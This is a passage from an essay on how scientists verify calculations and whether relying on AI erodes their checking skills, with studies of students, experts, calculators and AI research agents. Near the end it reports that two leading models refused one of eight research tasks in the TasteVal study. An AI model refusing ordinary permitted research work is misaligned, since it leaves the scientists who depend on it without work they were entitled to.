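At 0.36 mm/s the two sides match. At 7.3 mm/s the drag is 20 times too large, so the grain would heat the water with 20 times the energy gravity provides. The same comparison exposes the wrong sign, which makes the drag 2.2 times too large. But the check is powerful because it requires nearly as much knowledge as the derivation, and a checker who can write this equation can also solve it for *v* and get the correct formula.

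Conservation checks can be much simpler than this, such as counting the patients before and after merging two tables. But they miss errors that leave the total unchanged. If a merge drops ten of 100 patients and duplicates ten others, the table still has 100 rows. A simulation could also account for every gram of silt in a tank and still have all of it sink 20 times too fast.

### Smaller steps

Many programs cannot solve an equation exactly, so they divide time into steps or space into a grid and calculate an approximation. The standard check is to repeat the calculation with smaller steps or grid cells and see whether the answer approaches a fixed value.

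A grain released from rest takes a moment to reach its final speed *v*∞. Ignoring the water it pushes along with it, a program can follow the grain with the rule

new speed = old speed + (Δ*t*/*τ*)(*v*∞ − old speed),

where Δ*t* is the length of a step and *τ* = 2*ρ*p*r*²/9*μ*, about 59 microseconds for this grain. After 59 microseconds the true speed is 0.227 mm/s. With 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, the program gives 0.246, 0.236, 0.232 and 0.229. Each doubling of the number of steps roughly halves the remaining error, as it should with this method. A user who does not know the true speed can still see that the changes are getting smaller in a regular way.

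Convergence shows that the program is solving its equations accurately, but the equations may be wrong. If the program had buoyancy pushing the grain down, its answers would converge just as well, to 0.50 mm/s. The checker also has to know how quickly the answers should converge, because a small change between two runs can mean that the calculation is moving slowly and is still far from its final answer. The gam function stopped too early in the air pollution studies for that reason.

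### Invented data and real measurements

A checker can test a statistical analysis by making up data with a known answer and seeing whether the analysis recovers it. Dominici's team measured the bias in gam this way. Suppose a geologist has a program that calculates grain size from sinking speed. She can invent a sample in which every grain has a radius of 10 μm, calculate the speeds, add random measurement error and run the program. If the program contains the 9/2 mistake, it reports a radius of about 2.2 μm.

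The check fails if she generates the speeds with the same faulty formula, because the two mistakes cancel and the program still returns 10 μm. The invented data must be generated independently of the analysis and resemble the real data in the ways that affect the result. Real silt contains flat grains and clumps, so a program that does well on perfect spheres might do badly on a river sample.

Comparison with a measured value can expose almost any large enough error, including a mistaken assumption about the physics. For a grain a hundred times larger, with a radius of 1 mm, Stokes' law gives a speed of 3.6 metres per second. This answer passes the checks on units, equal densities and energy, but a real grain of that size sinks at about 0.3 metres per second. The law holds only when water flows smoothly and slowly around the grain, and the energy check does not reveal this because it uses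 the same law for drag.

The checker needs to know how far a correct result could differ from the measurement. Water at 30 °C is about a fifth less viscous than at 20 °C, so the small grain would sink at 0.45 mm/s instead of 0.36. A checker who forgot about temperature might look for a bug that did not exist, while one too willing to blame the temperature or the shape of the grains might explain away a real bug, as Geoffrey Chang's group did with its poorly fitting protein model.

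### Means that cannot exist

Arithmetic alone can expose some errors. Suppose a paper reports that 20 people answered a question on a whole-number scale from 1 to 7, with a mean of 3.47. Their answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 69/20 = 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no total gives 3.47.

Nicholas Brown and James Heathers called this check GRIM, for granularity-related inconsistency of means. In *The GRIM Test*, they examined 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals and could test 71 of them. Of those 71, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean and 16 contained several.

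GRIM works best on small samples. With 20 people, a mean can end in only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals, so a mean with random decimals would fail the test 80% of the time. With 80 people it would fail 20% of the time, and with 100 or more every two-decimal mean is possible. The test also misses any wrong mean that happens to be possible.

A result can fail this check and still be right. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the mean could be 66/19, which is 3.47. The paper would then have misreported the number of answers, which is a smaller problem. The checker needs only division and rounding to find the inconsistency, but must know how people collect and report such data to judge whether it matters.

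### A wrong sign in a proof

Most of these checks need a number, and a mathematical proof often doesn't provide one. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

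If the settling formula has a wrong sign, anyone can compare the speed it gives with how fast mud settles in a jar of water. A proof usually has no units to check, and no laboratory measurement can show whether its theorem is true. Whoever noticed the wrong sign in the proof probably had to follow the argument or try the construction on a case with a known answer, and few people can do either in an advanced area of mathematics. Lean would have rejected the faulty step if the papers had included code for it to check.

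OpenAI treated publication as part of the checking. Its spokesperson said the company welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, corrects errors when they are found and withdraws papers it cannot fix, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (金融界, 2026). The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions.

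Together, the withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. That is a low rate for unreviewed mathematics, but the news report appeared only three days after the release, when few people could have read more than a handful of the papers closely. The withdrawals show that checking caught at least one serious error quickly. They also show why the order of checking matters, since a wrong sign in one paper can invalidate the others that build on it.

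### Students judging AI answers

Most studies of how well people judge AI answers have tested students. Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, showed 102 first- and second-year physics students four answers to each of three questions. They told the students that ChatGPT had written every answer, but one of the four for each question was the researchers' own correct solution. ChatGPT's answers were all wrong, incomplete or misleading.

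On the easy and medium questions, the students rated the correct solution as the most accurate, by a wider margin if they thought they knew the topic well. The hardest question was why scraps of paper at the bottom of a stirred glass of water collect in the middle, which most of the students had never studied. On that question, they rated one of ChatGPT's flawed answers as highly as the correct one. They saw little difference in how well the answers to any of the questions were written, so they could not have used the writing to decide which answer to trust.

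In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) had 27 students, most of them from physics and related subjects, use ChatGPT to solve four problems from a physics olympiad for schools. The students only read the answers, and they wrongly took nearly half of the ChatGPT-supported solutions to be correct. They averaged 1.04 points out of 12, and 12 students scored zero. Those who had done better on an earlier physics test tended to do better on these problems.

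The researchers had picked problems that ChatGPT could not solve directly, and the students had only 30 minutes for all four. The study therefore tested students who were in a hurry and using a model that was usually wrong. That was a fair test in 2023, but the situation is now unusual. In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, Bralin and Rebello (2026) found that OpenAI's o4-mini, which is no longer a recent model, solved about 90% of the problems in a standard university textbook. It solved 96% of the text-only problems and 79% of those that also required it to use a picture.

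Better models leave fewer errors to catch, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. o4-mini made more mistakes on the more difficult problems, where students also have the most trouble. According to research reviewed in *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), students often notice errors in simple calculations but accept them uncritically in complex ones. They also tend to trust an answer more when it has a longer explanation, even if the answer is wrong.

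Some students do question AI solutions. Suárez and González (2026), in *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, gave 20 trainee physics teachers the problem of finding the electric field near one end of a charged rod. The trainees wrote down how they would judge a solution, tried the problem themselves, and then had ChatGPT or Gemini solve it. All 20 AI solutions were correct, but no trainee accepted one outright after a first reading. Sixteen leaned towards accepting it but wanted to check something, and four did not accept it.

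They were cautious for different reasons. The eight who had solved at least part of the problem looked at signs, units and the logic of the method. The other 12 could not follow the integrals. One wrote of the integration steps, "I do not know whether they are correct." Someone in that position cannot tell a good solution from a bad one, so being cautious about every solution is only slightly better than trusting them all.

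Limiting cases offer a way round the integrals, and the exercise included two of them. For a rod of length *L* and charge *Q*, the part of the field that points directly away from the rod, at a distance *d* from its end, is

*E* = *kQ* / (*d*√(*d*² + *L*²)),

where *k* is a constant. Far away, *L* hardly matters and the formula becomes *kQ*/*d*², the field of a single point of charge, which is how a distant rod should look. Very close to a long rod, it becomes *kQ*/(*dL*), which falls off in proportion to distance, as it does near a long charged wire. A trainee who could not do the integral could still test the answer in both situations.

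Passing both tests would not prove the formula right. The wrong formula *kQ*/(*d*(*d* + *L*)) has the correct units and behaves properly far away and close up, but it is 29% too low at *d* = *L*. To find that error, somebody would have to do the integral or calculate the field numerically at an intermediate distance.

### Whether doing the work teaches the checking

In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them*, Borse, Bralin and colleagues (2026) found that solving a problem is not always the better preparation for critiquing a solution. This qualifies the worry that trainees will learn less about checking if software does the solving, though trainees who have solved a problem do seem better placed to judge someone else's solution. The researchers gave 24 groups of three students a flawed o4-mini solution to a problem about a ball rolling inside a spinning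 bowl. The solution skipped the numerical calculation needed for an accurate graph and included only a rough sketch.

Beforehand, 15 of the groups had spent half an hour solving a simpler problem about a rolling ball. Many of these groups then accepted the flawed solution because it looked polished, and several others criticised it because they misunderstood the physics. The other nine groups had spent the half hour criticising an AI solution to the simpler problem, guided by 15 questions. These nine groups more often noticed the missing calculation and the undefined symbols.

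The comparison is exploratory, since the researchers looked for patterns in what the groups wrote and gave no counts. The second set of groups also knew from the guiding questions what kinds of fault to look for, and half an hour is very little practice of either sort. Even so, the comparison suggests that checking is partly a skill of its own, which students can practise directly. If that is right, a laboratory that uses AI for most calculations could make up for some of the lost practice by having students look for faults in finished work.

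Judging a result still depends heavily on knowledge of the subject. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026) cites a study of students who used ChatGPT as a laboratory partner. Groups that were stronger in physics, or that understood language models better, were more able to judge its answers, while weaker groups were more likely to accept them as true.

Beginners had the lowest detection rate. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues programmed an introductory statistics tutoring chatbot to make particular factual errors. The 177 learners could consult an online textbook and search the internet, and they earned a small bonus for reporting mistakes. On average they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). They got 25 to 30% of the affected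 practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% among learners whose chatbot made no errors.

Some of the learners checked only when an answer conflicted with what they already believed. This works for experts but fails for beginners, who have few beliefs about the subject for a wrong answer to contradict. Learners who trusted the chatbot less caught more of its errors. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), by the same team of Li, Song and colleagues, lists overtrust, mental overload and the pull of short-term gains as reasons why learners miss errors. It does not list loss of skill, since beginners in statistics have little skill to lose.

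### Experts and planted errors

Professionals do better, but a test with planted errors suggests that they still miss many. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who rate teaching videos reviewed the output of an AI system that also rates them. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of the errors where the AI had wrongly reported something and 40% of those where it had wrongly failed to report something, which fits other evidence that people find omissions harder to spot.

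A 10% rate of false alarms becomes a problem when the AI is usually right. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Experts with these rates would catch 22 of the errors and object to 95 correct outputs, so about four in five of their objections would be mistaken. If the AI improved until only 10 outputs were wrong, they would catch four or five errors and raise 99 false alarms. Experts who keep finding that the AI was right may reasonably stop objecting, and then they will miss the few errors that remain.

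Rating a lesson requires more judgement than checking a settling speed, so scientists might do better on problems with definite answers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten subject experts reviewed a language model's answers to questions about scholarly papers. All ten pointed out incorrect answers without being told what to look for, and several noticed that the model had misunderstood basic scientific principles or confused technical concepts. Experts can therefore recognise such errors when they read closely, but the study didn't measure what share they catch, because nobody planted a known number of errors and counted the ones the experts missed.

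None of these studies followed people over time, so they cannot show whether anyone's ability to check had declined. They do suggest that a decline would do the most harm on hard or unfamiliar problems, because people who know the subject well catch more errors and that knowledge matters most there.

### What software can check

Software can do much of this checking. A program can track units if somebody declares them, and many numerical packages automatically shorten their steps until the answer stops changing significantly. GRIM can be written in a few lines of code. A current language model can attempt every check described here, though somebody may have to ask it to. Bralin and Rebello (2025), in *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics*, cite an older study of 40 realistic physics problems in which ChatGPT by default did not evaluate its own solution, the last stage of problem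 solving, though it went through the other stages.

Catching a wrong sign does not always take much understanding. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) discusses testing AI systems by planting errors in physics papers. A randomly flipped sign makes an equation inconsistent with the ones around it, which ordinary algebra can reveal. The paper therefore recommends planting errors that are consistent with the rest of the algebra but physically wrong, such as using a formula where it doesn't apply. The 1 mm grain falling at 3.6 metres per second is an error of this kind.

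Comparing a result with a known answer is also risky if the known answer is wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had five AI models mark physics answers against a reference solution that the researchers had deliberately made slightly wrong. On five of the longer questions, all five models gave zero marks to answers that a human marker had judged fully correct. The researchers picked out these cases as the most striking, so the cases do not show how often models make this error. Published results can be wrong too. Between 2001 and 2006, an AI system that deferred to the published structure of MsbA would have marked a correct structure as a mistake.

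Software seems most reliable at the checks that need the least knowledge of the subject. The harder tasks are choosing a special case that would reveal an error, knowing roughly how large the answer should be, and deciding whether to trust a reference. Language models are improving at all three, but little is known about how quickly scientists' own ability is changing.

| Check | What the checker must know | Can software do it? | What is known about decline |
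|---|---|---|---|
| Units | The units of each quantity, and simple algebra | Yes, once somebody declares the units | School algebra lasts for decades in people who went on to calculus |
| Limiting cases | A special case with an obvious answer | It can work out the case, but choosing one takes knowledge of the subject | One group of physics majors lost about a quarter of their grasp of mechanics concepts during their degree |
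| Order of magnitude | Typical sizes, often from experience | Partly, if it has reliable values to compare with | Unknown; trainees may never acquire it if tools produce all their numbers |
| Conservation laws | What must stay the same, and how to add it up | Yes, once somebody specifies the quantity | Unknown; it depends partly on the same physics concepts as limiting cases |
| Smaller steps or a finer grid | How quickly the answer should settle | Yes, for the most part | Unknown; the gam error looks more like neglect than lost skill |
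| Invented data | How real data arise | Yes, but it may repeat the mistake in the analysis | Unknown |
| Measured values | The literature, and how uncertain the measurements are | It can find and compare values, but may defer to a wrong one | Unknown; reading summaries instead of papers could weaken it |
| GRIM | Division, rounding and the number of answers | Yes | Little to lose, since the method is recent and easy to learn |
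| Following a proof | The argument and its definitions | Yes, if the proof is in a language such as Lean; somebody must still check the statement | Unknown |

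## When losing a skill does no harm: the calculator objection

Scientists have given up many skills without regretting it. Before pocket calculators, a physicist who wanted to multiply 37 by 52 could look up their logarithms in a printed table (1.5682 and 1.7160), add them to get 3.2842, and find the number with that logarithm, 1,924. For rough work, physicists could use a slide rule, which adds logarithms as lengths along sliding scales. Early programmers wrote assembly language, in which each line is usually one instruction to the processor. Programmers now leave that to a compiler. Few scientists today could do any of this well, but science is better off because people make fewer mistakes and spend the time saved on harder problems.

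Perhaps AI will turn out the same way. Every generation tends to mistake the skills it had to learn for the essence of its subject. On this view, unaided performance is the wrong thing to measure, since nobody judges an astronomer by what she can see without a telescope. Some people would go further and stop teaching the old skills. In 1999, when many Americans blamed calculators for students' poor mathematics, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics published a proposal by Anthony Ralston to abolish pencil-and-paper arithmetic in schools.

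### Lessons with calculators

Researchers have tested whether calculators weaken students' skills far more thoroughly than whether software weakens scientists' skills. *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) pooled 529 effects from 79 reports that compared students who used calculators with students who learned the same mathematics without them. Hembree published the analysis with his supervisor, Donald Dessart, in 1986. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) did the same with 307 effects from 53 later studies.

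Some of the studies let students keep their calculators in the final test, and others took them away.

| Analysis | Tests with calculators | Tests without calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Hembree | Students of low and average ability did better at computation and problem solving, and those of high ability only at problem solving | Average students did better at both, except in Grade 4; students of high and low ability did about the same |
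| Ellington | Students of all grades and abilities did better at both | Problem solving improved in all grades; computation improved among low-ability students and average high-school students and stayed the same among the rest |

Only the last column measures unaided performance. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an earlier review of 34 studies, also found that calculators improved computation most clearly when students could use them in the test. It found little benefit to students' understanding of concepts.

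This is the best evidence that people can use a tool for years and keep the skill it replaces. But the students also learned to calculate by hand, because their teachers had added calculators to ordinary lessons. The results are therefore weak evidence about Ralston's proposal, just as a calculus course that postponed manual algebra is weak evidence about dropping it. In Hembree's analysis, the only group that did worse was in Grade 4, when American children are nine or ten and many are still learning written multiplication and division. Calculators may have kept these students from acquiring the skill, though one bad result among so many grades could also be chance. Scientists need skills that last and carry over to new kinds of problem, but Ellington had too little data to show whether the students' skills did either.

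### When the calculator is wrong

Using a slide rule gave people practice in estimating. A slide rule shows the same digits for 37 × 52, 3.7 × 5.2 and 370 × 0.52, so the user has to estimate the answer to know where the decimal point goes. A calculator supplies the decimal point, so the user doesn't have to estimate.

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested whether students still notice an absurd answer. They programmed an on-screen calculator to give wrong results on certain problems, in one study by adding 15%, and recorded whether students reported a suspicion, overrode the answer or redid the calculation. According to Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors*, 482 undergraduates at two American universities took part. When the calculator showed that a woman born in 1945 was 114 years old in 1994, 47% showed no suspicion.

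The students' failure to notice the wrong answers looks more like neglect than a lost skill, since an undergraduate can subtract 45 from 94. Offering students a reward for good performance made their answers more accurate overall but did not make them more suspicious. LaCour pointed out that students now get less practice at calculating, but the study did not compare them with an earlier generation. The students' trust was also reasonable up to a point, since a real calculator does not add 15% to its answers. But pressing a wrong key does produce a wrong answer, and it looks no different from the ones these students accepted.

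### Four conditions

Losing a skill to a tool does no harm if the tool rarely errs, its errors are obvious or caught by something else, it stays available, and nobody needs the skill to check anything else. The first two conditions can partly make up for each other, because a tool that errs often is tolerable if every error is obvious. People tend to forget the last condition. For example, a biologist who lets software count the cells in her cultures may miss contamination that she used to notice while counting.

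| Condition | Pocket calculators | Statistical packages | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool rarely errs | Yes; nearly all the errors are the user's | Usually, if the settings suit the data | It depends on the task and on the model |
| Errors show, or something else catches them | Large ones do, if the user makes an estimate | Often not, though experts can compare one package with another | Lean can check a proof, but nothing comparable checks a summary or a choice of method |
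| The tool stays available | Yes | Mostly, since users can often keep an old version | Less certainly, since companies replace models and models refuse some requests |
| Nobody needs the skill to check anything else | Mostly true, apart from estimation | Partly true; knowing a method also helps in judging other people's papers | Often false |

Calculators nearly meet all four conditions. Packages do well on the first and third but can fail the second, as the faulty defaults did.

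Language models have improved so fast on the first condition that any verdict on it will soon be out of date. The third condition is less secure than it looks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) could test two of the best models on only seven of its eight research tasks, because the models refused to do the other one. A laboratory whose scientists had forgotten how to do such work would have been stuck unless it found another model.

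The fourth condition is the hardest for language models to meet. A scientist who gives up long division can still check an answer against her knowledge of the subject and the literature. But a language model can carry out the analysis, summarise the papers the result should agree with, and judge whether the result is plausible. A scientist who hands over all three tasks may get answers that agree because they share a mistake, and she has no independent way to check them.

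### How accurate the tool has to be

The formula for the undetected-error rate, *u* = *e* × (1 − *c*), shows how the first two conditions trade off. If a tool gets 1% of results wrong (*e*) and its users catch 80% of the mistakes (*c*), then 0.2% of results are wrong without anyone knowing, or two in 1,000. If the users lose some of their skill and catch only 30%, the number rises to seven. To bring it back to two, the tool would need an error rate of

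*e* = 0.002 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.29%,

which makes it 3.5 times as accurate as before. That is a modest improvement by the standards of recent AI, and a tool that achieves it makes up for the whole loss.

Output matters too, because software lets scientists produce more.

| Tool's error rate | Share of errors caught | Hidden errors in 1,000 results | Hidden errors in 10,000 results |
|---|---|---|---|
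| 1% | 80% | 2 | 20 |
| 1% | 30% | 7 | 70 |
| 0.29% | 30% | 2 | 20 |
| 0.029% | 30% | 0.2 | 2 |

If output rises tenfold, the tool has to become 35 times as accurate to keep the number of hidden errors at two. Someone reading a single paper has no reason to care about the total, since the risk for any one result depends only on the rate of hidden errors. The total matters more to a field that has to find and correct its mistakes.

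The rate of hidden errors matters most to people who combine many results. A project that builds on 50 earlier ones has about a 10% chance of including at least one hidden error if the rate is 0.2%, and about a 30% chance if it is 0.7%.

A tenfold rise in output can also weaken checking even when nobody has lost any skill. Suppose a laboratory uses a tool with a 1% error rate to produce 10,000 results, so 100 are wrong, but has time to check only 1,000. Its staff still catch 80% of the errors in the results they check, but that is only 8 of the 100. The other 92 get through, compared with 70 when less skilled people check everything.

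Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose two tools each carry out 10,000 analyses, and nobody catches their mistakes. The first makes 100 errors, each of which wastes one working day. The second makes only one error, but it leads a team to spend 1,000 working days on the wrong drug. The second tool wastes ten times as much time even though it makes far fewer errors.

Rare errors are difficult to count. A tool that errs 0.29% of the time has a 5% chance of getting about 1,030 results right in a row, so to be reasonably sure that a tool is at least that accurate, someone would have to check more than 1,000 of its results and find no errors. For an error rate of one in 10,000, they would have to check about 30,000. Checking requires the skill that the tool is supposed to make unnecessary, and it may have to be repeated when a new version comes out, so most scientists can safely lose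 the skill only if a few keep it.

### Trusting other people, and notebooks

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) is a well-known defence of this arrangement, in which a few people know and the rest trust them. Hardwig begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that if person B has good reasons to think that person A has good reasons for a belief, B can rationally hold it too, even if B could never follow A's reasoning. In his view, people who insist on working everything out for themselves end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. He considers depending on others in this way essential to science.

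Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose an AI system gets 99% of results right, a scientist working alone gets 90% right, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 results, the AI is right and the scientist wrong 99 times, and the reverse happens nine times. She would make things much worse by always preferring her own answer, but if she rechecks each disagreement, she will look again at 108 results that include nine of the AI's ten errors. Her skill helps her find those errors even though she is far less accurate than the AI. If she loses it, she has no answer of her own to compare with the AI's.

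Hardwig also argues that a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. A student may trust a supervisor, who trusts a software package that its developers tested against known results. If the supervisor instead trusts a language model's answer to a new question, the evidence may be in a proof that Lean has accepted, but often there is only the model's record on other questions. Hardwig adds that laypeople who question an expert can expose only the more obvious frauds and incompetents. A scientist who no longer understands a method is in much the same position when questioning an AI system.

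Clark and Chalmers (1998) offer a bolder defence of the objection in *The extended mind*, arguing that a person's mind can extend to things in the environment. The philosopher Brie Gertler explains that, on their account, a calculator somebody always carries and consistently uses may be part of her system for thinking. Testing her without it would then be like testing her with part of her brain switched off, and a low score would not show that she had lost anything.

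The main example in "The Extended Mind" is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook. He always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, believes what he reads in it without question, and has written in it only things he had already accepted. A language model on a phone may meet the first two of these conditions, but it fails the last because most of what it produces is new to the user. Believing that new material without question, as the third condition requires, amounts to automation bias.

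Even if the argument is right, it doesn't fully support the objection. Otto's notebook could be part of his mind and still have the wrong address for the museum, because counting it as part of his mind doesn't affect how accurate it is.

### Six Chinese scientists

Working scientists argued both sides in *有了AI，人的科研能力是否会退化* ("With AI, will people's research ability decline?"), a 2026 debate in the newspaper Guangming Daily. Ye Tao, an engineer who combines data from several sensors, thinks researchers will get worse if they hand over their thinking to AI. When a camera and a motion sensor go out of sync, Ye wants researchers to ask where the error comes from, how much difference one millisecond makes compared with three, and whether to fix the hardware or correct the data. Those who just ask an AI get a solution without learning when it fails. Ye expects the gap in ability between researchers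 to widen, with some becoming weaker and others, who use AI to attack their own conclusions, thinking more deeply than before.

Luo Tao, who studies concrete dams, sees students asking language models for original thesis topics and getting mostly rearrangements of earlier work. In Luo's experience, good questions start with an odd crack or a strange reading on site. Miao Dongjing, of China's national metrology institute, predicts that scientists will lose their sense of where an error might be before they lose the ability to correct one. This could be tested. If Miao is right, heavy users of AI should do as well as other people when told which step of an analysis is wrong, but worse when they have to find it themselves.

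Chen Xiaole, a pharmacy researcher, denies that there will be any decline. Isolating one active peptide (a short chain of amino acids) used to take weeks or months. Chen describes a Chinese team that faced thousands of peptides from a marine product and used AI to help choose 20 of 96 promising candidates for laboratory tests. This is a good case for the objection, because the tests show which of the 20 do not work. But the other 76 were not tested, so nobody would find out if the software had wrongly rejected an active peptide.

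Chen Xi, who maps the brain of a larval zebrafish from 22,887 thin slices, discusses problems with a language model, whose replies include questions. When the images did not line up, Chen Xi asked what would follow if the errors were systematic instead of random. The model listed slices in the wrong order, distorted images, uneven staining and mechanical drift as possible causes, each of which had to be ruled out. The exchange was useful, but Chen Xi had the idea of systematic error, which a beginner might not have considered.

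Zhang Zhengde, of the Institute of High Energy Physics, describes an AI agent that fits models to neutron-scattering data. It matched human experts on five materials and was about five times as efficient, but five materials are too few to show how often it errs. Zhang also argues that building such systems forces scientists to write down, as rules and constraints, what they had known only from experience. Some expertise might then survive in writing after individuals have lost it.

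None of the six measured anyone's skills, and they disagree less than their headlines suggest. Chen Xiaole and Zhang are relaxed about losing routine skills because they expect people to keep making the important decisions. Their argument would no longer hold if AI took over those decisions too.

### Whether judgement will stay human

Scientists often put this expectation in terms of taste, meaning good judgement about which problems and experiments are worth the effort. King, who built some of the first robot scientists, is optimistic about automating research in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), but says people are still better at identifying important questions. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason this advantage might last. Models learn from published papers, which leave out most failed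 experiments and much of what people know only from working in a laboratory.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested one part of taste, the design and interpretation of experiments. They set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The model or person being tested proposed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the code in every attempt. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each.

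The efficiency score was the expert's computing time divided by the model's, so if the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a result and a model needed 20, the model scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' efficiency scores had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, had doubled only about every 15 months.

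A few years ago, most people would have counted choosing the next experiment as human judgement. It would be unwise to assume that models won't take over the other parts of judgement, or to plan a student's training around what models cannot yet do. Neither the models' submissions nor the experts' contained an entirely new idea.

The tasks did suit the models in one respect, because each experiment quickly produced a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. With so few tasks, that drop could be chance, and the experts never had to work without scores. The drop still fits the second condition. Scientists may lose little by letting a model choose when every attempt gets a reliable score, because a bad choice soon becomes obvious, but much research offers no such score.

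Jaffe and Sherburn did not test the choice of problems, where the evidence still favours people. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with papers scientists published in 2026. The models reached about 18% of the human level at matching the ideas in those papers. The test is harsh because a better idea that nobody had pursued would count as a miss. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that models' ideas covered a much narrower range than people's, although individual ideas can look as good. Taste is also hard to score because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a test of judgement from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's preferred answers only 77% of the time.

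The experts in *TasteVal* were also still better than the AI models at one skill used in checking results. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be luck. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck.
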